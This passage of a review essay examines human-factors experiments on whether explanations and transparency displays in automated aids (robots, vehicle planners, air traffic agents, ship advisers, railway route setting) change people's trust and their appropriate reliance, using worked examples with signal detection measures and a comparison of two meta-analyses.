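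The messages seem to have made trust worse, since the camera was just as faulty as before. Participants who received only verdicts trusted the good robot 2.08 points more than the faulty one. The gap was 0.50 points among those who received observations and 0.03 among those who received confidence figures. In Lee and See's terms, the messages reduced the resolution of trust.

Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the faulty robot more because its messages made it more useful. For example, if the robot reported that its camera showed nothing but its microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation, the participant could put on the gear whatever the robot's verdict. Participants with the faulty robot made the correct decision 72 per cent of the time when they received only verdicts, 92 per cent with confidence figures and 87 per cent with observations.

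This justifies the higher ratings if participants were rating how much the robot helped them to reach their goal, which is what Lee and See mean by trust. It does not if they were rating how well the robot could detect danger, because that had not changed. The ratings concerned the robot's ability, which suggests that participants were rating detection, but they may not have separated the two.

The messages may also have raised trust by helping participants complete their missions. With the faulty robot, 52 per cent of missions succeeded when participants received verdicts alone, compared with 97 per cent with confidence figures and 94 per cent with observations. Participants rated their trust after each mission, and a participant who had just failed one would probably trust the robot less, however well they understood it.

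It is also unclear whether the messages improved understanding. Participants with the faulty robot rated their understanding of how it made decisions at 5.51 out of 7 when they saw confidence figures, and 3.66 when they saw only verdicts. But a confidence figure contains no information about how the robot decides. Wang and colleagues found this concerning, and pointed out that these participants could not have worked out that the camera was at fault. Since the confidence figures raised trust about as much as the observations did, the experiment is better evidence that disclosure raises trust than that giving reasons does.

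### Explanations before the task

In an earlier experiment, Dzindolet and others gave participants an explanation before the task began, which Wang and colleagues contrast with their own messages. An explanation given beforehand cannot help people identify individual bad recommendations. Wang and colleagues think this one served more or less as an excuse for the system when it was unreliable.

*The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) reports two driving-simulator experiments on information of this kind. Participants repeatedly rated their trust while the car drove itself. In the first experiment, every participant received a request to take over control, and some also experienced a malfunction. Trust grew early in the drive, fell after a takeover or a malfunction, and recovered as the car drove on without errors.

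The second experiment also varied transparency by giving some participants fuller information about the system before the drive. Their trust did not fall after a malfunction, while the trust of participants with less information fell and then recovered. This fits Lee and See's view that trust is more stable when it rests on more than performance.

Trust can be stable without being calibrated, though. A driver who already knew that the system could fail in a certain way learns little when it does, so she has no reason to trust it less. But if the failure is worse or more frequent than the information led her to expect, her trust should fall, and an excuse that kept it steady would do harm. The difference in trust was also temporary, since drivers with less information regained theirs.

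### Full, contrastive and no explanation

Winikoff's experiment came closer to testing reasons. It concerned software agents whose designs represent beliefs, goals and preferences, which the agents can cite to explain their actions. If such an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen, a full explanation contains six items, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. A contrastive explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's needs only two: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

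Participants read three short scenarios describing the actions of each of two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and an uncrewed aircraft that searches for people. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations and a third received none. After exclusions, 104 people remained, about 35 in each group.

On Hoffman and colleagues' questionnaire, which runs from 1 to 5, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the aircraft. With full explanations it was between 3.0 and 3.17 for both systems. The differences between the two kinds of explanation were statistically significant. But median trust without explanation was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the aircraft, and neither kind of explanation differed significantly from that. The experiment is evidence that a short, focused explanation produces more trust than a long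 one, but not that either produces more trust than no explanation.

Winikoff concludes that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but the difference in trust ratings was not significant. The evidence comes from a separate question about whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, participants who received no explanation were more confident that the system had done so than those who received a full one. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can put people off. Participants might also have disagreed with something in the full explanations, much as Muir and Moray's operators reacted to harmless faults.

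Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust counts as better trust. But the experiment did not include an untrustworthy system, so it cannot show whether contrastive explanations would also have made people trust a bad system more. Participants had nothing at stake and never used either system.

Simulators can come closer to real supervision. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a simulated spaceflight task that changes as participants work. It assesses trust, performance, workload, situation awareness and which explanations people prefer. Preference has to be measured separately because it can differ from trust. Winikoff's participants preferred the full explanation in two scenarios, although contrastive explanations produced more trust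 overall.

### What air traffic controllers noticed

Most people in these experiments were not experts. Only three of Wang and colleagues' 140 participants had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked professional controllers to comment aloud while watching two software agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, followed rules and decided one instruction at a time, and the other, Falcon, planned the routes of many aircraft together.

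For any aircraft the controllers selected, the display marked the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with it. Falcon also displayed its plans. The controllers found this somewhat helpful, and used it to work out why the agents behaved as they did. On one occasion, the display showed them that Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the faster one was gaining at only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". At that speed it would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles, the minimum distance that controllers keep between aircraft at similar heights.

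The controllers were also baffled when Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have let navigate for itself. Procter and colleagues report that the controllers could understand an agent and consider it safe, yet still not trust it if its work fell short of their professional standards. Repeated lapses further reduced their trust. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

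Fuller information was not always easier to use. Falcon's display of complete plans had advantages, but the controllers generally found Hawk easier to understand, and one called Falcon's display "a lot to interpret".

Procter and colleagues' findings are preliminary because they come from comments instead of trust ratings. No controllers watched the agents without the displays, so the study cannot show whether the displays raised or lowered trust overall. But the comments fit Muir and Moray's result that people lose trust when automation looks incompetent, even if no harm follows. They also suggest that explanations may affect experts and novices differently. A controller who learns why Hawk treats a slow catch-up as a problem can see that the reason is poor, whereas a novice might find the same explanation reassuring.

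## Reliance as behaviour, and whether explanation improves it

The air traffic controllers who disliked Hawk's methods were only watching it. Had they been supervising real traffic, they could have disliked its methods just as much and still left aircraft to it. Reliance is what people do, so an experimenter can record it without asking for anyone's opinion, but the word covers several behaviours. The vehicle operator relies on automation when she:

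- accepts the aid's recommendation
- recalls a vehicle because an engine warning has come on
- leaves a vehicle alone because no warning has come on
- hands over a task, such as planning a route
- stops comparing the aid's figures with her map
- sees a vehicle do something odd and lets it carry on

Joachim Meyer, who studied how people respond to warnings, used "reliance" only for staying passive while a warning system is silent, and "compliance" for acting because it has raised an alert. Different kinds of error in the system affect the two behaviours. If an engine warning catches every fault but usually comes on for no reason, the operator should check the engine before acting on the warning, but can safely leave a vehicle alone while it is off. If the warning never comes on falsely but misses half the faults, she should act on every warning and keep checking the engines when there is none.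 A single score for both behaviours would hide this difference. Most researchers who study decision aids nevertheless call both of them reliance.

Explanations usually come with a recommendation or an alert, and systems rarely explain why they haven't issued one. Experiments in which people accept or reject explained recommendations therefore test compliance in Meyer's sense, and are weaker evidence about supervisors who mostly monitor the system.

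Operators can also check more or less without changing what they choose. If one operator accepts Plan A after finding the storm on her map and another accepts it without reading it, their choices look identical until the aid makes a mistake. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) therefore measured how often people verified the automation, as well as how accurate and timely their decisions were.

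### What an acceptance rate hides

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with advice from AI. It adopted a definition in which people rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The review excluded studies that measured only how often people agreed with the advice or switched to it.

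For example, the vehicle operator completes 100 missions without explanations, 100 with explanation A and 100 with explanation B. The aid's plan is right on 80 missions in each set. When she rejects the plan, she sends the other vehicle, which is the right choice only if the plan was wrong.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 72 | 72 |
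| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 74% | 86% | 74% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 2.56 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 78 | 90 |

The acceptance rate is the share of all recommendations that the operator accepts. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that she accepts, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that she rejects.

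Explanation B was far more useful than explanation A. It led the operator to accept 8 more right recommendations and 8 fewer wrong ones, so she made 16 more correct decisions. But the total number she accepted stayed at 74, so an experimenter who looked only at the acceptance rate would conclude that A increased reliance and that B did nothing.

Counting correct decisions is better, but it makes explanation A look more useful than it was. The operator made 78 correct decisions with it, but she would have made 80 by accepting everything unread. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites evidence that real people using highly reliable automation also tend to perform worse than the automation would alone. In Short's experiment, participants had to decide whether to close a school because of forecast snow, and they tended to depend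 on a highly reliable forecast less than they should have.

Sensitivity, written d′, comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(rate of accepting right advice) − z(rate of accepting wrong advice)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and −1.28 for 10 per cent. With explanation B, d′ is therefore 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, however often she accepts it. Explanation A leaves d′ slightly lower than it was without explanation, because it made the operator accept more advice, both right and wrong.

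A companion measure, c, describes this readiness to accept. It is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so a negative value means a tendency to agree. In the example, c is −0.42 without explanation, −0.90 with A and 0 with B.

### What the operator would have done alone

The operator may accept Plan A because the aid persuaded her or because she would have chosen it anyway. Experimenters can separate these by having people decide alone, then showing them the advice and letting them change their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with steps like these. It allows three more measures:

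- Switch fraction = switches to the aid's answer ÷ cases where the person's first answer differs from the aid's
- Relative AI reliance = switches to the aid's right answer ÷ cases where the person is wrong at first and the aid is right
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right answer ÷ cases where the person is right at first and the aid is wrong

In this example, the operator is right on 70 per cent of missions by herself, whether or not the aid is right. On the 80 missions where the aid is right, she first disagrees with it on 24 and switches to its answer on 18 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 18 ÷ 24, or 75 per cent. On the 20 where it is wrong, she first disagrees on 14, switches on 7 and keeps her own answer on the other 7, so her relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 14, or 50 per cent. Her switch fraction is 25 ÷ 38, or 66 per cent, which mixes good and bad switches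 just as the acceptance rate mixes good and bad acceptances. She accepts 87 recommendations in all, but the aid changes her answer on only 25 missions.

This procedure differs from most supervision, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Committing to an answer first makes the operator work through the mission, which she might otherwise not do. Participants in the vehicle experiments saw the recommendation immediately, so researchers cannot calculate these measures from those experiments.

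### What errors cost

Some errors are also worse than others. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation might lose a vehicle, while one who rejects a right recommendation might lose only an hour. If a wrong rejection counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong acceptance as 10, the errors in the table add up to 116 units without explanation (10 × 10 + 16), 148 with explanation A (14 × 10 + 8) and 28 with explanation B (2 × 10 + 8). Explanation A then does more harm than good, although it increases the number of correct decisions. It adds 4 wrong acceptances and removes 8 wrong rejections, so it does net harm whenever a wrong acceptance is more than twice as bad as a wrong rejection.

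Decision theory offers a benchmark that takes account of costs and of what the operator could have known. It is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the same information. The operator's shortfall then has two parts:

- Loss from accepting too much or too little = the ideal score − the ideal score at the operator's acceptance rate
- Loss from accepting the wrong ones = the ideal score at the operator's acceptance rate − the operator's score

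If every error again counts equally and the display contains enough information to expose all of them, the ideal score is 100. Without explanation, the operator accepts 74 recommendations. An ideal decision-maker limited to accepting 74 would accept only right ones, but would have to reject the other 6 right ones and so would score 94. The operator scores 74, so she loses 6 by accepting too few and 20 by misjudging which ones to accept. With explanation A, she accepts 86. The ideal decision-maker would then have to include 6 wrong ones, again scoring 94, so she loses 6 by accepting too many and 16 by misjudging which ones to accept. With explanation B, she loses 6 by accepting the wrong number and 4 by misjudging which ones to accept.

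By this benchmark, explanation A helped her choose what to accept, but by d′ it did not. The results differ because d′ compares the percentages of right and wrong advice she accepted, whereas the benchmark counts missions. Explanation A raised her acceptance of right advice by 10 points and of wrong advice by 20, but missions with right advice are four times as common.

A score of 100 may also be too demanding an ideal. If the aid uses an old weather report and the screen doesn't show the report's age, even an ideal decision-maker would accept the bad recommendation. An experimenter who blames the operator for that error mistakes a flaw in the display for poor judgement.

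### More right advice accepted, but no more errors caught

The vehicle experiments mostly report hit and correct-rejection rates, and the apparent effect of explanation depends on which rate is considered. Gegoff and colleagues assigned each of 193 participants an aid that gave both accurate information and the right plan on either 65 or 90 per cent of 120 missions. Participants learned only whether their aid was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. Both displays showed the aid's final score for each vehicle and which vehicle it rated better on each measure. The more detailed display also showed the storms and other conditions the aid had counted, and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

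With the simpler display, participants had a lower hit rate with the 65 per cent aid than with the 90 per cent aid, but with the detailed display there was no detectable difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected people from disusing the less reliable aid. But they counted a hit only if the participant accepted the right plan and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the right plan but overlooked a harmless miscalculation would not score a hit, despite having rejected no good advice. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in spotting errors in the information, which the detailed display made easier to see.

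The detailed display did not help participants reject wrong plans. Participants using the 90 per cent aid rejected 65 per cent of wrong plans with the detailed display and 67 per cent with the simpler one. They accepted about a third of the wrong plans even when the display showed that the aid had left out a storm or misjudged its effect. Participants who had the detailed display and the 65 per cent aid rejected more of the wrong plans, 76 per cent.

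Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the detailed display less closely when the aid had usually been right. Participants also made correct decisions faster with the detailed display, in 13.5 seconds on average against 18.0, and reported less workload. They could have been faster because they checked less, or equally because the graph spared them some arithmetic. The experiment did not record where people looked, so it cannot distinguish those who ignored the calculation from those who misread it. Participants with the 90 per cent aid also had few errors to catch, because its information was inaccurate on only 12 missions and it could still recommend the right vehicle on some of those.

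*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested 131 students with an aid that was right on 75 per cent of missions. Each student used both a simple display, which showed how the aid weighted time, discoverability and fuel, and a full display, which added the aid's comparison of the vehicles and its calculations. The study used an ordinary hit rate, so participants scored a hit just by accepting the right plan. With the full display, they accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust, but they did not reject wrong advice more often.

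In this experiment d′ improved, and c showed a stronger tendency to agree with the aid. The shift in c does not necessarily mean that misuse increased. If the hit rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent while people accept the same 30 per cent of wrong advice, d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.81 and c moves from −0.16 to −0.38. The full display brought a real benefit, but it did not help people catch the aid's errors, which is the supervisor's job.

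Other experiments with uninhabited vehicles have had both better and worse results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites Mercado and colleagues (2016) as finding that transparency led to more accurate use of an agent's advice and higher trust, without slower decisions or more workload. Some of their displays also showed uncertainty about the environment, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Statements of uncertainty can raise hit rates, but participants saw them together with the agent's reasoning, so we cannot tell from this result how useful they would be alone. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), however, found that more transparency made people reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity, which is closer to explanation A in the example.

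In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft found that a more transparent display helped participants use an automated aid more accurately, but did not offset the harm done by time pressure.

### Confidence labels and reminders to check

If people overlook errors because they check too little, telling them when to check might help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this by showing about half of its participants whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the aid was right at about those rates.

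The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, but participants did use them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong, did not detectably improve. The lower label also did not help them more with the full display than with the simple one, as it should have if it had prompted them to study the aid's calculations.

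McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on an aircraft. But when their aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do better by disagreeing with it, and some said they did. In the vehicle experiment, always disagreeing with low-confidence advice would have produced the wrong choice 60 per cent of the time.

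*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct reminder. When participants' trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The reminders did not make participants' use of the aid more accurate or add to the benefit of a more transparent display, which again improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust.

### When a reason exposes the mistake

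Explanation helped people reject wrong advice in an experiment reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Sixty people each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching its cameras for threats. Over three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 6 of which were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from their commander's messages, which reported whether a danger on the original route was real or had cleared.

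One group of 20 saw only the suggestions and accepted an average of 3.25 of the 6 wrong ones. A group that also saw the reason for each suggestion accepted 1.14. But a group that saw both the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as 1 hour or 6 hours, accepted 2.65.

The reasons probably helped because participants could check them against a single fact. A suggestion to avoid fog is plainly wrong if the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared. In the vehicle experiments, by contrast, people had to compare several symbols and numbers on a graph with those on a map. The age of the information was harder to use, because participants had to decide whether a report from 4 hours ago still applied. Wright and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity encouraged complacency.

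The study measured complacency by counting the wrong suggestions that participants accepted, but some may have accepted them deliberately. Participants had learned that the suggested route was always at least as safe as the original, so accepting every suggestion risked little more than an unnecessary detour. Eight participants accepted all 6 wrong suggestions, and 6 of the 8 were in the group that saw no reasons.

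Wright and colleagues also timed decisions, assuming that complacent people decide faster. The group that saw only reasons made the fewest mistakes, but when its members accepted a wrong suggestion, they took 6.1 seconds, compared with 8.0 seconds in the group without reasons. A plausible reason may have satisfied them sooner. However, only 11 people in the reasons-only group accepted any wrong suggestion, so the difference is weak evidence.

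In a second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route. Seeing the agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because participants could compare the routes themselves. Adding ambiguous information still appeared to make performance worse.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the statistics of the experiments they reviewed, but two later projects tried. Both used meta-analysis, which converts each study's result into an effect size and averages these. A common effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

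Sargent, Walter and Wickens (2023) covered 81 studies and reached a favourable result. Short gives their average effects of adding or increasing transparency, including separate figures for routine work and for occasions when the automation failed:

| Effect of transparency on | Overall | Routine work | Automation failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
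| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors less when the automation failed than when it worked normally. This fits the vehicle experiments, in which transparency helped people accept good advice more than it helped them catch bad advice. The results for dependence are harder to interpret. Transparency increased dependence most when the automation failed, which is when people should depend on it less, yet it still reduced their errors. The averages for dependence and errors may come from different sets of studies, and so from different people.

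Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was stricter about which experiments to combine. The project found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. It grouped them by how many types of information a display added (one, two or more), so that each analysis compared similar changes. Rajabiyazdi's comparison of the reviews lists no such grouping for the review by Sargent and colleagues.

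Strict criteria left few experiments in each group. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that one analysis, of ten experiments, does not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because ten experiments can easily be too few to confirm a real benefit.

The size of this uncertainty depends on the number of experiments and how much they differ. For experiments of equal size, the standard error of the average effect is √((τ² + v) ÷ k), where k is the number of experiments, v is the variance from testing a limited number of people, and τ² is the variance of the true effect between experiments. If the average effect is 0.3, τ is 0.5 and each experiment has two groups of 25 people, v is about 0.08. With ten such experiments, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to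 0.66, which includes zero. With 81, it runs from about 0.17 to 0.43. The two meta-analyses could therefore reach different conclusions even if the average benefit were the same in both.

More studies are less helpful for predicting what transparency will do in one new system, which is what a designer needs to know. In the same illustration, even with 81 experiments, the effect in a new system could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.69 to 1.29. Transparency can have a clear average benefit and still do harm in many individual systems. The larger review is good evidence that transparency has tended to help in the systems researchers have tested, but a designer cannot assume that any particular display will help.

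Neither average isolates the effect of explanation, because raw weather data counted as transparency in Short's experiments and Rajabiyazdi's criteria allowed any disclosure of information about the automation. Both averages could also overstate the benefit of transparency if researchers or journals were less likely to publish experiments that found nothing. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias.

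Rajabiyazdi's own experiment did test the effect of giving reasons. In it, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with the help of a machine-learning aid. The aid displayed how much each measurement had influenced its answer, the rules it had followed, or both. The experiment found no evidence that giving reasons improved reliance decisions, trust, performance or workload, although with 24 people it could have missed a modest effect.

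Studies of advice from artificial intelligence are similarly divided. Raees and Papangelis looked at attempts to make reliance more appropriate, of which explanation is only one. They classed the effect as positive in seven studies and negative in five, and found no explicit effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed.

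## Whether trust carries the effect of explanation to reliance

Explanation sometimes changes how much people trust automation, and it sometimes changes how they rely on it. Chen and colleagues expect the first change to bring about the second. Their expectation depends on three premises:

1. Explanation changes the supervisor's trust in the automation.
2. A change in trust changes reliance.
3. The effect of explanation on reliance passes through that change in trust.

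Explanations can raise trust, and trust can raise reliance, even if trust carries little of the effect of explanations on reliance. Suppose explanations lead a vehicle operator to accept 10 more of every 100 correct recommendations from an automated aid. They also raise her trust by half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, and each extra point of trust leads her to accept 4 more. Trust then accounts for only 2 of the 10 extra acceptances. The other 8 must come from something else, perhaps because the explanations help her check the aid's figures. A designer who wanted a larger benefit would then do better to make the figures easier to check than to make the aid seem more trustworthy.

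Premise 1 has enough support to make the other premises worth testing. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, messages from a faulty robot raised trust in it by almost 2 points on a 7-point scale, although explanations in other experiments had no detectable effect on trust.

### Trusting people do not rely much more

If reliance followed from trust, people who trusted automation more would generally rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both and found that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was quite low. The individual results appear in an earlier version of the review, a chapter of Patton's dissertation (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*.

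The chapter lists 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used the automation or agreed with it. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, with an average of 0.15, and eight are negative. Squaring the average gives the share of variation that trust and reliance have in common, which is only about 2 per cent. The highest correlation comes from just six participants in one of Muir and Moray's experiments, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.24 and 0.97.

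Someone who believes premise 2 might blame poor measurement, since random error in either measure lowers a correlation. If 60 per cent of the variation in each measure were genuine and the rest noise, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.15. But nearly 80 per cent of the variation in each measure would have to be noise for a true correlation of 0.7 to appear as 0.15.

A better objection is that premise 2 concerns changes within one person, and a correlation across people can hide these changes. Suppose one operator rates her trust in the aid at 3 out of 7 and accepts 85 per cent of its recommendations, because she finds the task hard. Another rates it at 6 but accepts only 70 per cent, because she is good at the task. An explanation then raises both ratings by a point, and each operator accepts 5 more recommendations in every 100. Trust and reliance have risen together in each operator,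 but the one who trusts the aid more still relies on it less than the other does.

Experiments that vary the automation's reliability come closer to testing premise 2 because they show whether trust and reliance change together. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised both, though trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance. This gives the premise some support. However, reliability may have raised reliance directly, since people who see an aid make fewer errors have good reason to use it more, whatever their attitude to it.

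### An aid that explained its criteria

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports higher correlations from two experiments. Students steered a ship on a screen to avoid another ship, and an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The students had learned from the international collision regulations that they should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship. Caskade sometimes recommended a left turn instead, when that would keep the ships further apart or keep the student's ship closer to its course.

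In the first experiment, 72 students each made 40 decisions. Caskade advised a turn on 32 of these, and its advice was right on 28 of the 32, or 87.5 per cent. The students knew it was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong. They also learned before they started that it took account of the regulations as well as safety and efficiency. They followed 82 per cent of its correct advice to turn right and 61 per cent of its correct advice to turn left.

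Pharmer and colleagues conclude that explaining the criteria increased compliance. They compare their result with a 2020 study in which the aid did not take the regulations into account and participants followed 48 per cent of its left-turn advice. But the instructions were not the only change between the studies. The aid was also different, and the new scoring rewarded students for following the regulations. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the 2020 figure as 63 per cent, perhaps for a different set of decisions. Against that figure, compliance with left-turn advice did not increase. They also did not compare trust between the studies, so the comparison cannot show whether trust carried any effect.

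The second experiment did have a proper control group. All 56 students learned Caskade's criteria, and half of them also saw its confidence in each recommendation, which ranged from 65 to 80 per cent. This time only 75 per cent of its turn advice was right. The confidence figures made no significant difference to trust (an average of 7.24 out of 10 with them and 8.10 without) or to compliance (75 per cent with them and 72 per cent without). Since premise 1 failed here, the experiment cannot show whether a change in trust would have affected compliance.

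Trust and compliance correlated at 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, the correlation was 0.59 among students who saw confidence figures and 0.67 among those who did not. Pharmer and colleagues consider these correlations low, because trust leaves between 55 and 80 per cent of the variation in compliance unexplained. But the correlations are far higher than Patton's average.

Compliance may have caused some of this trust by showing the students that following Caskade worked. They rated their trust once, at the end, after receiving a score for each decision. In the second experiment, those who followed Caskade more often also steered more safely.

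The timing of the ratings also weakens Pharmer and colleagues' claim that students followed Caskade's advice less on hard problems because they trusted it less there. Compliance in the second experiment fell from 81 per cent on the easiest problems, where Caskade was never wrong, to 64 per cent on the hardest, where it was wrong on 5 out of 12. But a single rating at the end cannot show that trust fell on hard problems and recovered on easy ones. The students may just have looked at the two ships and preferred their own judgement.

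### More trust but no detectable change in compliance

In another naval task, explanation did raise trust. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, had 126 people find the one hostile ship among six by moving their own ship and watching how the others responded. A hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its movements. After five moves, an aid that was right 87 per cent of the time highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half the participants also received a reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

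Participants who received reasons rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, against 5.03 for the others, a statistically significant difference. They agreed with the aid on 88 per cent of trials, against 86 per cent for the others, and on 74 per cent of the trials where it was wrong, against 68 per cent, but neither of these differences was significant. They had probably read the reasons, since they paused for longer when the first one appeared.

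The rise in trust was too small to test premise 2 well, although the result looks like a failure of that premise. If trust affected compliance as strongly as Pharmer and colleagues' correlations suggest, an extra 0.46 points of trust would have raised compliance by about 2 percentage points, roughly the difference between the groups. If the link were as weak as Patton's average, compliance would have risen by about half a percentage point. The results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in compliance to a rise of about 5 percentage points, so the experiment could not distinguish between these two possibilities.

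Patton and colleagues suggest that the reasons helped little because participants could already see how the highlighted ship was behaving. When they chose the right ship, they also identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, with or without the reasons. Following the ships' movements may also have left participants with too little working memory to use the written reasons. In either case, a reason could make the aid seem more trustworthy without helping participants decide whether it was right.

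### Signallers who trusted their automation

Professional supervisors may work with the same system for years, much longer than the hour or so that laboratory participants spend with an aid. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied British railway signallers who all had at least five years' experience with Automatic Route Setting, software that sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late trains to prioritise. The signallers supervise the software and can set a route themselves before it does, or switch it off for a section of track.

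A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded the signaller's activity every 5 seconds. The signallers spent between 1 and 19 per cent of their time intervening, with an average of 9 per cent. They then completed a questionnaire. Balfe and colleagues analysed the responses of 19 signallers, and compared those who had intervened most with those who had intervened least at similar times on the same workstations.

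The signallers who intervened least agreed more strongly that they trusted the software and that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. This fits the idea that understanding produces trust, which produces reliance. However, trust made no detectable difference to how much time the signallers spent monitoring, and their opinions of the software's competence did not vary with how much they intervened.

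The study is better evidence that trust and reliance go together in real work than that one causes the other. Nobody varied what the signallers knew, so a signaller who understood the software well might have trusted it and left it alone for separate reasons. Frequent intervention might also reduce trust, if signallers notice more of the software's poor decisions while correcting them. The groups were also small, with eight signallers and five. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened far more on one day than on the other, although trains ran smoothly on both, so a 90-minute observation may not be typical of a person's work.

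### Aviators and drone supervisors

Trust and reliance are not always related, even among experienced professionals. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators do four simulated tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could hand any task to automation on their own initiative or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. They completed Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire after each of four five-minute trials.

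The aviators' trust did not predict how long they left the automation on, how often they chose to use it or how often they followed a prompt. The kind of task was a better predictor of whether they chose to use it. They automated resource management on 59 of 68 occasions and tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt their workload was higher.

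With 17 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. It also found no difference in use between automation that was 70 and 90 per cent reliable, although in other experiments people relied more on automation that was more reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. Trust would have little influence on whether busy operators use automation if they have decided that almost any help is better than none.

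*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for premise 2. Participants monitored two drones on their way to a destination while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, although it worked perfectly. They had no reason to use it less based on its own performance, so they plausibly did so because their loss of trust in the unreliable drone had spread to it. Muir and Moray's operators, by contrast, did not lose trust in one component when a separate one failed.

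Premise 2 is therefore plausible in a weak form. Trust can affect reliance, but how much depends on what else influences the operator. None of the studies by Balfe, Ranes or Jackson varied explanation, so they cannot test premise 3.

### Other ways to change reliance

In experiments that do vary explanation, trust and reliance have each changed without a detected change in the other. The detailed display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment improved how participants used the aid but made no measured difference to their trust. In the hostile-ship task, giving reasons raised trust but made no measured difference to compliance. Both results depend partly on failing to detect a difference, which is weak evidence that there was none, but they suggest looking for causes of reliance other than trust.

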